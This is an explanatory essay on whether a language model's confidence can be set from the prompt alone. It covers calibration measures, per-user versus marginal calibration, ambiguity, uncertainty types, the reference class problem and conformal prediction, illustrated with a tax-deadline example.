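# Can a language model's confidence depend on the prompt alone, and what would calibration for each user require?

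## Confidence, calibration and what a prompt contains

A language model is a computer program, trained on a large body of text, that writes an answer by predicting one small piece of text after another. It can also give a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is correct. People use confidence to decide whether to rely on an answer or check it, so the number has to be accurate for the person who reads it.

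Suppose one person in Chicago and another in Leeds type "When is my tax return due?" into the same system. Both get the answer "April 15", with a stated confidence of 0.9. This is probably right for the person in Chicago. April 15 is generally the due date for people whose tax year ends on December 31, according to *Topic no. 301, When, how and where to file* from the IRS, the US federal tax agency. For the person in Leeds, the deadlines are 31 October 2026 for a paper return and 31 January 2027 for an online one, according to *Deadlines* from HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority.

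The model's training may have covered both countries' rules thoroughly, and it might give the right date nearly every time if the question named the country. Its model uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains when the user's meaning and needs are clear, could therefore be close to zero. But there is also uncertainty over users, that is, uncertainty about which user, with which meaning or circumstances, sent the prompt. People who ask how sure a model is are usually asking about model uncertainty, but the chance that an answer is right for a particular user depends on both kinds. Some uncertainty over users would remain even if the prompt named the country, since the British date depends on whether one files on paper, and an American whose fiscal year ends in, say, June has a different deadline. A prompt that omits information on which the correct answer depends is an underspecified prompt.

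Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make a similar distinction using older statistical terms. They class ambiguity and missing context as aleatoric uncertainty, which they call irreducible, and lack of knowledge as epistemic uncertainty, which more training data or better retrieval could reduce. They recommend that a model abstain when the uncertainty is aleatoric. That seems too strong for the tax question, because one more word from the user would remove most of the uncertainty, which is irreducible only if the model must answer from the existing prompt.

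### Where the number comes from

Systems commonly get a confidence number in one of three ways. One is to compute it from token probabilities. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens. Researchers often take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. Training fits these probabilities to the next token, not to whether the finished answer is correct, which is why *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) describes the raw values as often unreliable. The values also depend heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only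 the text before each answer. The mean token score was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

Stated confidence is simpler because the prompt asks the model to write down a probability. This works with any system, even if it hides its token probabilities, but the number is coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that on one of their tests ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases. The number can also depend very little on the answer. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models gave a correct answer only .056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one.

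A system can also sample several answers to the same question and use the share that agree as its confidence. If eight of ten samples give the same answer, the confidence is 0.8. The reasoning, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should give stable answers, though consistency does not guarantee correctness. If all ten samples read "April 15", the person in Leeds gets that answer with a confidence of 1.0. If the samples split between April and January, the split may reflect how often each country appears in the training text, which need not match the share of users from each country.

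### Calibration

Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $c$ be its confidence. Confidence is calibrated if

$$E[Y \mid c] = c$$

for every value of $c$ that the system uses. In words: of all the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct.

The value of $Y$ depends on the rule for grading answers. When Kim and Kang switched from a lenient matching rule to exact match, accuracy fell by .106 on average, although the answers hadn't changed. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets on which researchers test models, store one answer key per question, so $Y$ is the same whoever asks. But in the tax case, the same text has $Y = 1$ for a user in Chicago and $Y = 0$ for a user in Leeds.

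Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, and we can infer little from it about any one answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which is perfectly calibrated. Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on which answers are in the collection. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 50 to each of two users. If 48 of the answers to the first user and 32 of those to the second are correct, 80 of the 100 are correct and the system has marginal calibration, meaning calibration on average over all users and prompts together. It lacks per-user calibration, which has to hold among each user's own questions, because the frequency of correct answers is 0.96 for the first user and 0.64 for the second.

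Even on average, models' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 and found a mean stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Calibration figures for newer models are hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present the review as an illustration, not a full survey.

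### Three measures and what they miss

Ten answers are enough to show how the usual measures work. Suppose a model assigns confidence 0.9 to five answers, four of which are correct, and confidence 0.6 to the other five, two of which are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

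$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, each with weight one half, so the ECE is 0.15. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) separately. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, although in Kim and Kang's experiments the choice of estimator mattered far less than the text around the answer. A more serious problem is that ECE can be perfect even when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that reported its overall accuracy, 0.6, for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero.

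The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2$. A correct answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, and the ten answers together average 0.225. Lower is better, and on average a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the example, calibration adds 0.025, uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcomes are overall) adds 0.24, and resolution (how far the bins' accuracies spread around the average) subtracts 0.04. A rise in the Brier score might therefore mean worse calibration or merely harder questions.

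AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet on one correct and one incorrect answer, each drawn at random. AUROC is how often the correct one has the higher confidence. The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but makes calibration worse.

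| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 for five, 0.3 for five | 0.225 | 0.266 | 0.71 |

A confidence estimator can score well on all three measures without considering the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that saw only a question's difficulty, and gave all ten answers the same confidence, reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. This is encouraging for setting confidence from the prompt, but the estimator had each question's exact difficulty, and the simulation didn't include users for whom that difficulty could differ.

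All three measures are averages over whatever questions the tester chose, and averages can hide failures in parts of the set. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this with subject categories in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*. They had 13 models write two solutions to each problem, pick one and state a confidence, then compared the picks with a majority vote of three other models. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the best ECE, 0.199, against 0.260 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But on a score that gives credit only for categories in which a model is both accurate and calibrated, JiuZhang3.0-7B got 0.019 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 0.209. The absolute values deserve little weight because the vote is only a stand-in for the truth. The reversal is still a reason to be cautious about averages, and the same caution would apply if the categories were groups of users. Multicalibration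 is the formal requirement that a model be calibrated in every group of a chosen collection at once.

### The prompt and the full input

The prompt is the text a user sends in the current message. The full input is everything the model receives: the prompt, system instructions, earlier conversation, stored memory and retrieved documents. In commercial products the two can differ a great deal. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from their IP address and may use that location to rewrite a search query. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of context. It adds that the sources shown under a response may not include every factor that shaped it. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai service has a setting, off by default, that adds the user's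 city to the instructions it sends to model providers. With that setting on, the model receives different full inputs from the people in Chicago and Leeds even though their prompts are identical.

Laboratory tests have a milder form of the same problem. Kim and Kang mention that the released templates for one model family insert a default system message before the question, and that another family's message has a placeholder for the date, which stayed empty in their runs. The right answer to a question about the next tax deadline depends on the date.

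"Conditioned only on the prompt" can therefore mean two things. If the prompt is the typed words, $E[Y \mid \text{prompt}]$ averages over everyone who types them, whether in Chicago or Leeds. If the prompt is the full input, the average covers only people whose full input is the same. That group may all live in one city, or it may be a single person with a long chat history.

Research papers tend to write $x$ for both meanings of "prompt". *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the confidence a model can have before it starts to reason, $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, from the confidence it can have afterwards, $P(Y=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$, where $z$ is the reasoning text and $\hat{y}$ the answer. The paper estimates the first, question-only confidence, by sampling several answers to $x$ and taking the fraction that are correct. Which meaning of "prompt" is intended matters little on a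 mathematics problem, where $x$ normally contains everything that bears on the answer, but it matters a lot on the tax question. Reasoning can expose a slip in the arithmetic, but reasoning text that the model generates from $x$ alone cannot supply the country if $x$ gives no sign of it.

Adding information to the input helps only as far as it is relevant to the question. OpenAI warns that a VPN, which routes a connection through another place, may make the estimated location inaccurate. Even a correct location can mislead, because a British taxpayer on holiday in San Francisco still files taxes in Britain.

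### Four ways a user can matter

Who is asking can matter because users differ in what they ask, how they word it, what counts as correct for them, and what they do with the answer.

People differ in their operational profile, which is how often they send each kind of request. This matters if a model's calibration varies with the difficulty of the question, as Michael and colleagues found. They asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years, then computed the true probability from US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The same system would therefore be overconfident for a user who sends mostly hard questions and underconfident for one who sends mostly easy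 ones. The effect was much weaker in the reasoning models they tested, so it may be smaller in current systems.

Rewording a prompt changes the model's input. Two studies found different effects on confidence, but they tested different kinds of change. Xia and colleagues used prompts with the same meaning and found most of the methods they tested fairly robust to rewording. Kim and Kang saw token scores jump between a bare question and an instruction that also asked for a guess and a probability. A method can also be robust simply because it gives nearly every answer the same number.

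In the tax case, what counts as correct depends on the user, so $Y$ can change while the prompt, the answer and the confidence stay the same. A benchmark with one answer key per question cannot detect this, however many questions it has.

How someone will use an answer doesn't change $Y$ or $c$, but it does change how much they lose if the answer is wrong. Suppose checking an answer takes 5 units of effort. Someone who would lose 100 units by acting on a wrong answer should check whenever confidence is below 0.95, and someone who would lose 20 should check below 0.75. At a confidence of 0.9, the first person checks and the second does not. If the second person lives in Leeds, and 0.9 was about right only for Americans, they skip a check they needed.

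## Formal analysis of when the prompt is enough

Let $X$ be the prompt, $U$ the user who sends it, and $Y$ the correctness of the answer, 1 or 0 as before. The prompt is enough to set the confidence if knowing the user as well would not change the probability of a correct answer:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X, U) = P(Y=1 \mid X)$$

In statistical terms, $Y$ is independent of $U$ given $X$, or equivalently $I(Y;U \mid X) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. Users may still differ in what they ask, but any two who send the same words must have the same chance of a correct answer.

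The prompt is enough when all users get the same fixed system, the system receives nothing but the prompt, and one standard of correctness applies to everyone. Such a system answers a prompt $X$ with $\hat{y} = g(X, R)$, where $R$ stands for the random draws it uses to choose tokens, and the grade is $Y = s(X, \hat{y})$. Neither formula contains the user $U$. For a given prompt, only $R$ can change $Y$, and $R$ has the same distribution for everyone, so every user has the same chance of a correct answer. If a company routes paying customers to a larger model, $g$ differs between users, and their chances of a correct answer to the same prompt may differ too.

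The condition can also hold because the prompt gives away whatever matters about the user. "When is my Form 1040 due?" names an American tax form, so the asker's country adds almost nothing. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, analysed a general version of the problem, in which $X$ is any set of features and $A$ is any group that a person belongs to. They compared the best score that uses only the features with the best score that also uses the group. Under squared loss, which is what the Brier score measures, the cost of not knowing the group is

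$$E_X\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_A\bigl(E[Y \mid X, A] \mid X\bigr)\bigr]$$

This measure is the variance, across groups, of the outcome's probability among people with identical features, averaged over the features. If each user is a group and the features are the prompt, the measure is zero exactly when the prompt is enough.

Liu and colleagues also used census data on 48,842 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Leaving out the group attribute made the score only slightly less calibrated for the groups. They conclude that ordinary training gives calibration by group if, among other things, the other features roughly predict the group. A census record with 14 features is a favourable case because a one-line prompt may contain far fewer clues about its author.

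### How the condition fails

In the tax example, the right answer depends on a fact missing from the prompt. The grade is now $s(X, \hat{y}, S)$, where $S$ is the user's circumstances, and $S$ varies with $U$. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, gives the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. It cites an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries are ambiguous in this way.

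An ambiguous prompt can still satisfy the condition. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If all users had the same probability of meaning the 1967 film, they would all have the same chance of a correct answer, and knowing the user would add nothing. The condition fails if, say, older users more often mean the older film. Two readings can also share an answer, and then the user's choice between them cannot affect $Y$. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

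The condition also fails when the system receives information about the user outside the prompt. Suppose two people send the same hard arithmetic problem. One has a saved instruction to keep answers to a single line. The other has none, so the model writes out its working. The right answer is the same for both, but the model might reach it 60% of the time for the first person and 90% for the second. Redefining $X$ as the full input restores the condition, because $X$ then includes the saved instruction. But a full input with a long chat history may occur only once, leaving no earlier answers to the same input. To estimate how often the model is right, somebody then has to decide which inputs are similar enough to pool.

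A third failure occurs when the outcome includes what the user does next. For example, a company may care more about whether an answer solved the problem than whether it was true. Suppose a model's instructions for repairing a router are right 90% of the time, and wrong instructions never work. A technician carries out right instructions successfully 95% of the time and a beginner 50% of the time. The chance of a working router is then 0.855 for the technician and 0.45 for the beginner, although the prompt and the answer are the same. Defining $Y$ as the correctness of the text makes 0.9 right for both people, but the beginner probably wants to know whether the router will work.

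### A calibrated average can be wrong for every user

Marginal calibration can hide errors for each user even when the condition holds. Suppose a system receives two kinds of question and answers 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones correctly, whoever asks. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. User A sends 80% easy questions and 20% hard ones, and user B the reverse. The share of correct answers is

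$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.89$$

for A and

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.71$$

for B. If they send equally many questions, 80% of all answers are correct and the score has marginal calibration, but it is 0.09 too low for A and 0.09 too high for B.

The repair needs no data about users. If the system gives easy questions 0.95 and hard ones 0.65, its confidence is calibrated for A, for B and for anyone else who sends a mixture of the two kinds. In general, if the condition holds and $c$ is the true value of $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, then

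$$E[Y \mid c, U] = E\bigl[E[Y \mid X, U] \mid c, U\bigr] = E[c \mid c, U] = c$$

so $c$ is calibrated for every user at once. It also stays calibrated when the user base changes. If A started to send three times as many questions as B, overall accuracy would rise to 0.845 and the flat 0.80 would no longer be right even on average, while 0.95 and 0.65 would still be correct.

Using each user's average accuracy as the confidence score for all their questions also achieves per-user calibration. The score would be 0.89 for everything A asks and 0.71 for everything B asks. Liu and colleagues call the group version of this score pathological because it satisfies the calibration requirement without predicting well. Since all of A's answers get the same score, it doesn't help A decide which ones to check.

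| Confidence | Calibrated for A and for B? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every question | No | 0.160 |
| 0.89 for A, 0.71 for B | Yes | 0.152 |
| 0.95 if easy, 0.65 if hard | Yes | 0.138 |

The error in the top row is called grouping loss, and it arises when cases with different true probabilities share one score. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, split the Brier score into calibration loss, grouping loss and a remainder that no score could remove. For the flat 0.80 these are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375. They also asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and computed its confidence from how consistent its repeated answers were. Confidence was close to accuracy over the whole set and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all the Indian and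 Chinese people. These are the nationalities of the people in the questions, not of the users, so the prompt contained most of the information needed for a correction. Until somebody made that correction, a user who asked mostly about Indian scientists would still get poorly calibrated confidence. Because the model is old, the result is better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of the problem today.

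How close must a score be to the ideal before it works for each group? Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit. Under squared loss, a group's average calibration gap is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\text{excess loss}}{\text{group's share of the data}}}$$

where the excess is the loss above that of the best score that uses both the features and the group. In the example, the flat 0.80 has an excess loss of 0.0225 and each user has half the data, so the limit is 0.42, far above the true gap of 0.09. For one user in a million, the limit exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, unless the excess loss is below 0.00000025. A low average loss is therefore weak reassurance for any one person.

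The figures 0.95 and 0.65 describe kinds of question and not single questions. If the system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the standard of correctness is fixed, the answer to each prompt is simply right or wrong. The true value of $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ is then 0 or 1 for every prompt. An intermediate confidence reflects what the estimator cannot distinguish: 0.95 means that, of 100 prompts that look alike to it, 95 get right answers. (If the system samples its answers at random, intermediate values can also be real, because the same prompt may get a right answer in seven runs out of ten.)

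For a deterministic system with a fixed standard, the prompt is always enough in principle, but the estimator's summary of the prompt may not be. Suppose an estimator classes 100 questions as hard, 20 from user A and 80 from user B, and A's happen to be easier than B's. The system gets 17 of A's right and 48 of B's, or 65 out of 100. A confidence of 0.65 therefore looks perfect for hard questions, but the rates are 0.85 for A and 0.60 for B. Knowing the user would improve the confidence, but only by substituting for a difference between the questions that a better estimator could have found in the text. An experiment in which user data help therefore does not prove that the prompt lacks the information.

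The fixed standard is also an assumption. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used language problems with 100 human judgments each. Suppose 60 of the 100 people chose the same label as the model. If the answer key is the majority vote, $Y = 1$. If the judge is a person drawn at random, $Y = 1$ with probability 0.6. If each user is their own judge, $Y$ is 1 for 60 of them and 0 for the other 40. Dogah rescaled the confidence of small models to fit either the majority labels or the full spread of judgments. Measured against that spread, the majority fit did worse in all nine comparisons, by a mean Brier score difference of 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. The language models had at most 340 million parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. Even a perfect fit to the spread would give 0.6 for everyone in this example, without showing which people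 disagree.

### Uncertainty about what the user means

To separate model uncertainty from uncertainty over users, let $t$ be what the user means. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a weighted average over the possible meanings:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

Kirchhof and colleagues use a formula of this type, where $t$ is the task the user has in mind. The weights $p(t \mid x)$ represent uncertainty about meaning, and $p(y \mid x, t)$ represents the uncertainty that remains once the meaning is clear. The same average works for correctness if $P(Y=1 \mid x, t)$ replaces $p(y \mid x, t)$.

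Suppose that 70% of the people who send the tax question mean country A and 30% mean country B. The model always answers for country A and gets A's date right with probability 0.95. Its answers are never right for country B. The probability of a correct answer over the whole population is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.665$$

A system that stated a confidence of 0.665 would be calibrated on average for this prompt but not for users in either country, because the answer is right 95% of the time for people in A and never for people in B. Better training on A's tax rules could raise accuracy in A from 0.95 to 1 and the population average to 0.70, but the answer would still always be wrong for people in B.

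In Liu and colleagues' formula, the loss from not knowing the user's country is the variance of the two probabilities, $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.95^2 = 0.190$. This is about 85% of the total Brier score of 0.223 for a constant confidence of 0.665. Knowing the country would remove 0.72 of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

For one user $u$, the weights become $p(t \mid x, u)$:

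$$P(Y=1 \mid x, u) = \sum_t p(t \mid x, u)\, P(Y=1 \mid x, t)$$

This assumes that who the user is no longer matters once the meaning is clear. For someone who files taxes in both countries and means each country half the time, the result is 0.475. For most people, one weight is close to 1, and the difficulty is finding out which one.

Even the population weights are hard to get from a model. The method of Nahum and colleagues has a model write several clarified versions of a question, groups those with the same meaning, and weights each meaning by how often it came up or by a model's estimate of how likely it is. In one of their examples, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", they consider the US reading typically more likely than the Canadian or Australian one. That is reasonable for the world as a whole but would probably be wrong on a Canadian bank's website. Sampling from the model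 would not reveal the error, because $p(t \mid x)$ depends on who uses the service.

Whether the prompt is enough to set the confidence also depends on the answer. A reply that gave both countries' dates, each labelled, could be right for everyone, and the same underspecified prompt would again be enough. This works for two countries but becomes unwieldy for fifty. Kirchhof and colleagues advise against the extremes of giving a very long answer that covers every possibility and asking so many questions that the user loses interest.

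### Why repeated samples can agree

Confidence based on agreement among samples measures how much the model's answers vary, not how much users' meanings vary. If 95 of 100 samples give country A's date, the resulting confidence of 0.95 is right for people in A but 0.95 too high for people in B.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can be confident in its answer to an ambiguous question. The model tends to settle on one reading and answer it consistently. Its samples then agree and the answer's tokens have high probability, so confidence based on either signal is high. The models tested, which did not include reasoning models, almost never asked for clarification when a question lacked key context.

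A model may answer an ambiguous question consistently because it knows only one reading. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model can produce. A model whose training data covers only the 2016 version of *The Jungle Book* will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time. Its samples agree because of a gap in its knowledge, but they look just as consistent as a model's answers to a clear question. In their tests, larger models produced more of the valid answers, but even the best fell well short of producing them all.

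In other cases, the model could give other answers but rarely does. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes. They got only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs exist. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the physicists on a reference list. Asking more directly for variety recovered some of the missing answers. Euclid's proof is correct for every user, so getting it harms no one. But the result shows that ten identical samples are poor evidence that a question has only one acceptable answer.

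Disagreement among samples can also mislead. Goloburda and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. If the model spreads its answers evenly over 20 suitable animals, each has a probability of 0.05, so the samples rarely match even though all of them are correct. Agreement measures only how concentrated the answers are, so as an estimate of correctness it is too low here and too high in the tax example. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same criticism of semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes their spread, because it treats an answer as reliable if every sample has the same wrong meaning.

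One improvement is to have the model write out the possible meanings, answer each one, and treat the question as ambiguous if the answers differ. Nahum and colleagues show two ways this can go wrong. First, a model that has learned only country A's tax rules may give A's date even when the clarified question names country B. All the readings then have the same answer, and the estimated ambiguity is zero. Second, a clear question appears ambiguous when two rewordings with the same meaning get different answers. They propose skipping the answers and measuring only how many distinct meanings the model lists and how evenly they are spread. Across three benchmarks, this raised the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions from 60.85 to 63.34, where 50 is chance. The gain is small and neither score is good. Estimating confidence also requires answering each meaning, because a list of meanings does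 not show which of them the model's answer is wrong for. Under their measure, the question about the tallest building counts as ambiguous even when every reading has the same answer.

CircleClar, a method from Tang and colleagues, prompts the model several times for all plausible answers, has it write a clarified question for each, and then has it answer those questions repeatedly. An answer stays on the list only if the model reliably gives it again. This can uncover a second reading that never appears in ordinary samples, but it cannot find readings the model has not learned, and the list doesn't show how many users mean each one.

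### Aleatoric, epistemic or neither

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however good the model is, rather than epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's own lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) do the same.

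Kirchhof and colleagues argue that uncertainty from an underspecified prompt is neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic. Suppose a user asks a chatbot "When is my tax return due?" and the text so far is $x_t$. Nothing in $x_t$ determines the country, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, and the reply would remove the uncertainty, so it also looks epistemic. One could object that the reply changes the input to $x_{t+1}$ and leaves the uncertainty at $x_t$ as it was. Kirchhof and colleagues respond that the chatbot can already ask at $x_t$. They agree with an older engineering argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the choice of label depends on which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce, and is ultimately subjective.

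The tax example supports the point that the remedy lies with the user rather than in more training, but "neither" seems too strong. Once the input is defined, not knowing the country causes a definite loss, 0.190 in the example, that no score based on that input can avoid. One of the definitions that Kirchhof and colleagues review equates aleatoric uncertainty with the variance left at each input, and it covers this case without contradiction. The dispute is about whether the system can ask a follow-up question. A system that answers a batch of stored questions overnight cannot, so the uncertainty is irreducible in practice.

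A better reason to say "neither" comes from how people estimate the two types. One formula that Kirchhof and colleagues discuss divides the total spread of a model's predictions into the average spread within each plausible version of the model (aleatoric) and the disagreement between versions (epistemic). Suppose every version answers the tax question with country A's date and complete certainty. The total is then zero, so both parts are zero, even though 30% of users get a wrong answer. The uncertainty over users is missing from the total, so dividing the total more finely would not reveal it. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite evidence that estimates of the two types are almost perfectly correlated in practice, but their main illustration comes from image classifiers, and the argument about chatbots doesn't depend on that evidence.

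Later papers label ambiguity differently but give similar advice. Nahum and colleagues call it aleatoric but still list asking for clarification as a suitable response. Goloburda and colleagues call it reducible and also recommend asking for clarification. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) describes the division between aleatoric and reducible uncertainty as too crude for language models, though useful as a starting point. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes underspecification from gaps in the model's knowledge.

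Asking the user does not always help, since the user may not know the missing information either, as Kirchhof and colleagues note. A person in Leeds who has not decided whether to file on paper cannot say which of the two British deadlines applies. An answer that gives this person a single date has an intermediate chance of being right, even if the system knows exactly who is asking.

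## Formal limits on calibration for one person

Nobody has yet graded the answer a user has just received, so its confidence has to be based on other answers. Somebody must decide which ones are similar enough to count. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that this is hard because one can classify an event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

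Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, repeat a well-known example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 0.01 if we class him as an attendee, 0.9 if we class him as a scout and 0.67 if we class him as a Canadian. An obvious rule is to use the narrowest group, but that group contains only Alfred. (Taken literally, the numbers settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so the one person in both groups must have paid. With one more payer the puzzle returns.)

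An accountant in Leeds belongs to several groups, such as British users, accountants and perhaps people who write short prompts, and a model may have a different success rate in each. This reference class problem remains even if the model's confidence is treated as a degree of belief. Hájek argues that it affects subjective interpretations of probability as well as those based on frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that the difficulty is knowing which facts should constrain the belief.

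### From groups to individuals and back

Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, examines two ways to connect group frequencies with a probability for one person, and finds both wanting.

One way to estimate an individual's risk is to use the rate in a group of similar people. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within 12 months, we choose a few characteristics, such as age, sex and smoking, and take the death rate among people who share them with him. For a frequentist, this rate is Sam's own risk only if those characteristics include everything relevant about him. Someone who treats probability as personal belief needs only a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means having no reason to distinguish Sam from the others in the group. But we usually know more about Sam than those few characteristics. Matching on more of them shrinks the group until only Sam is left, and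 Dawid sees little evidence that the death rate would settle before then.

The other route starts with individual forecasts and checks them against group frequencies. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every evening, using any method. Dawid requires the average forecast to match the share of rainy days, first over all days, then among days with the same forecast, and finally in every subset of days that one could pick out using only the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters with the same information both pass this last test, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero over time.

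This result holds only in the limit, although it seems to give each day its own probability without anyone having to choose a group. A forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so the test doesn't determine the probability for any particular day. Also, no method can guarantee a pass whatever the weather does.

The forecasts also depend on the forecaster's information. On days when one forecaster says 0.4, another who also knows the wind speed might say 0.2 or 0.6, and both could be calibrated. Similarly, a confidence based on the prompt and a different one based on the prompt and the user's country can both be calibrated. Dawid keeps the idea of individual risk, but suggests sometimes restricting the information to a few characteristics so that there is enough data to test the forecasts.

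### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to replace a single prediction with a set of possible values that contains the true one with a guaranteed frequency. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with a simple version called split conformal prediction. Suppose a model predicts how many days a tax refund will take, and we want 90% coverage:

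1. Fit the model on part of the data.
2. Use it on 99 further cases and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 12 days.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus 12 days.

If the new case comes from the same population as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is among the smallest 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, although a bad one produces wide intervals.

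The guarantee is marginal, so coverage might be 96% for one user and 84% for another. As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out, many applications need predictions that are valid for a given individual. The ideal is conditional coverage,

$$P\bigl(V \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for every input $x$, where $V$ is the true value, $C(X)$ is the set and $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, here 0.1. This is easy if $X$ has only a few possible values, because one can carry out steps 2 and 3 separately for each. Each value then needs at least nine cases. With fewer, the interval has to be infinite.

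If $X$ is continuous, so that no exact value repeats, no method can use a finite sample to give a useful distribution-free guarantee of conditional coverage, meaning one that holds for every possible population. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) credits this result to a 2005 work by Vovk and colleagues.

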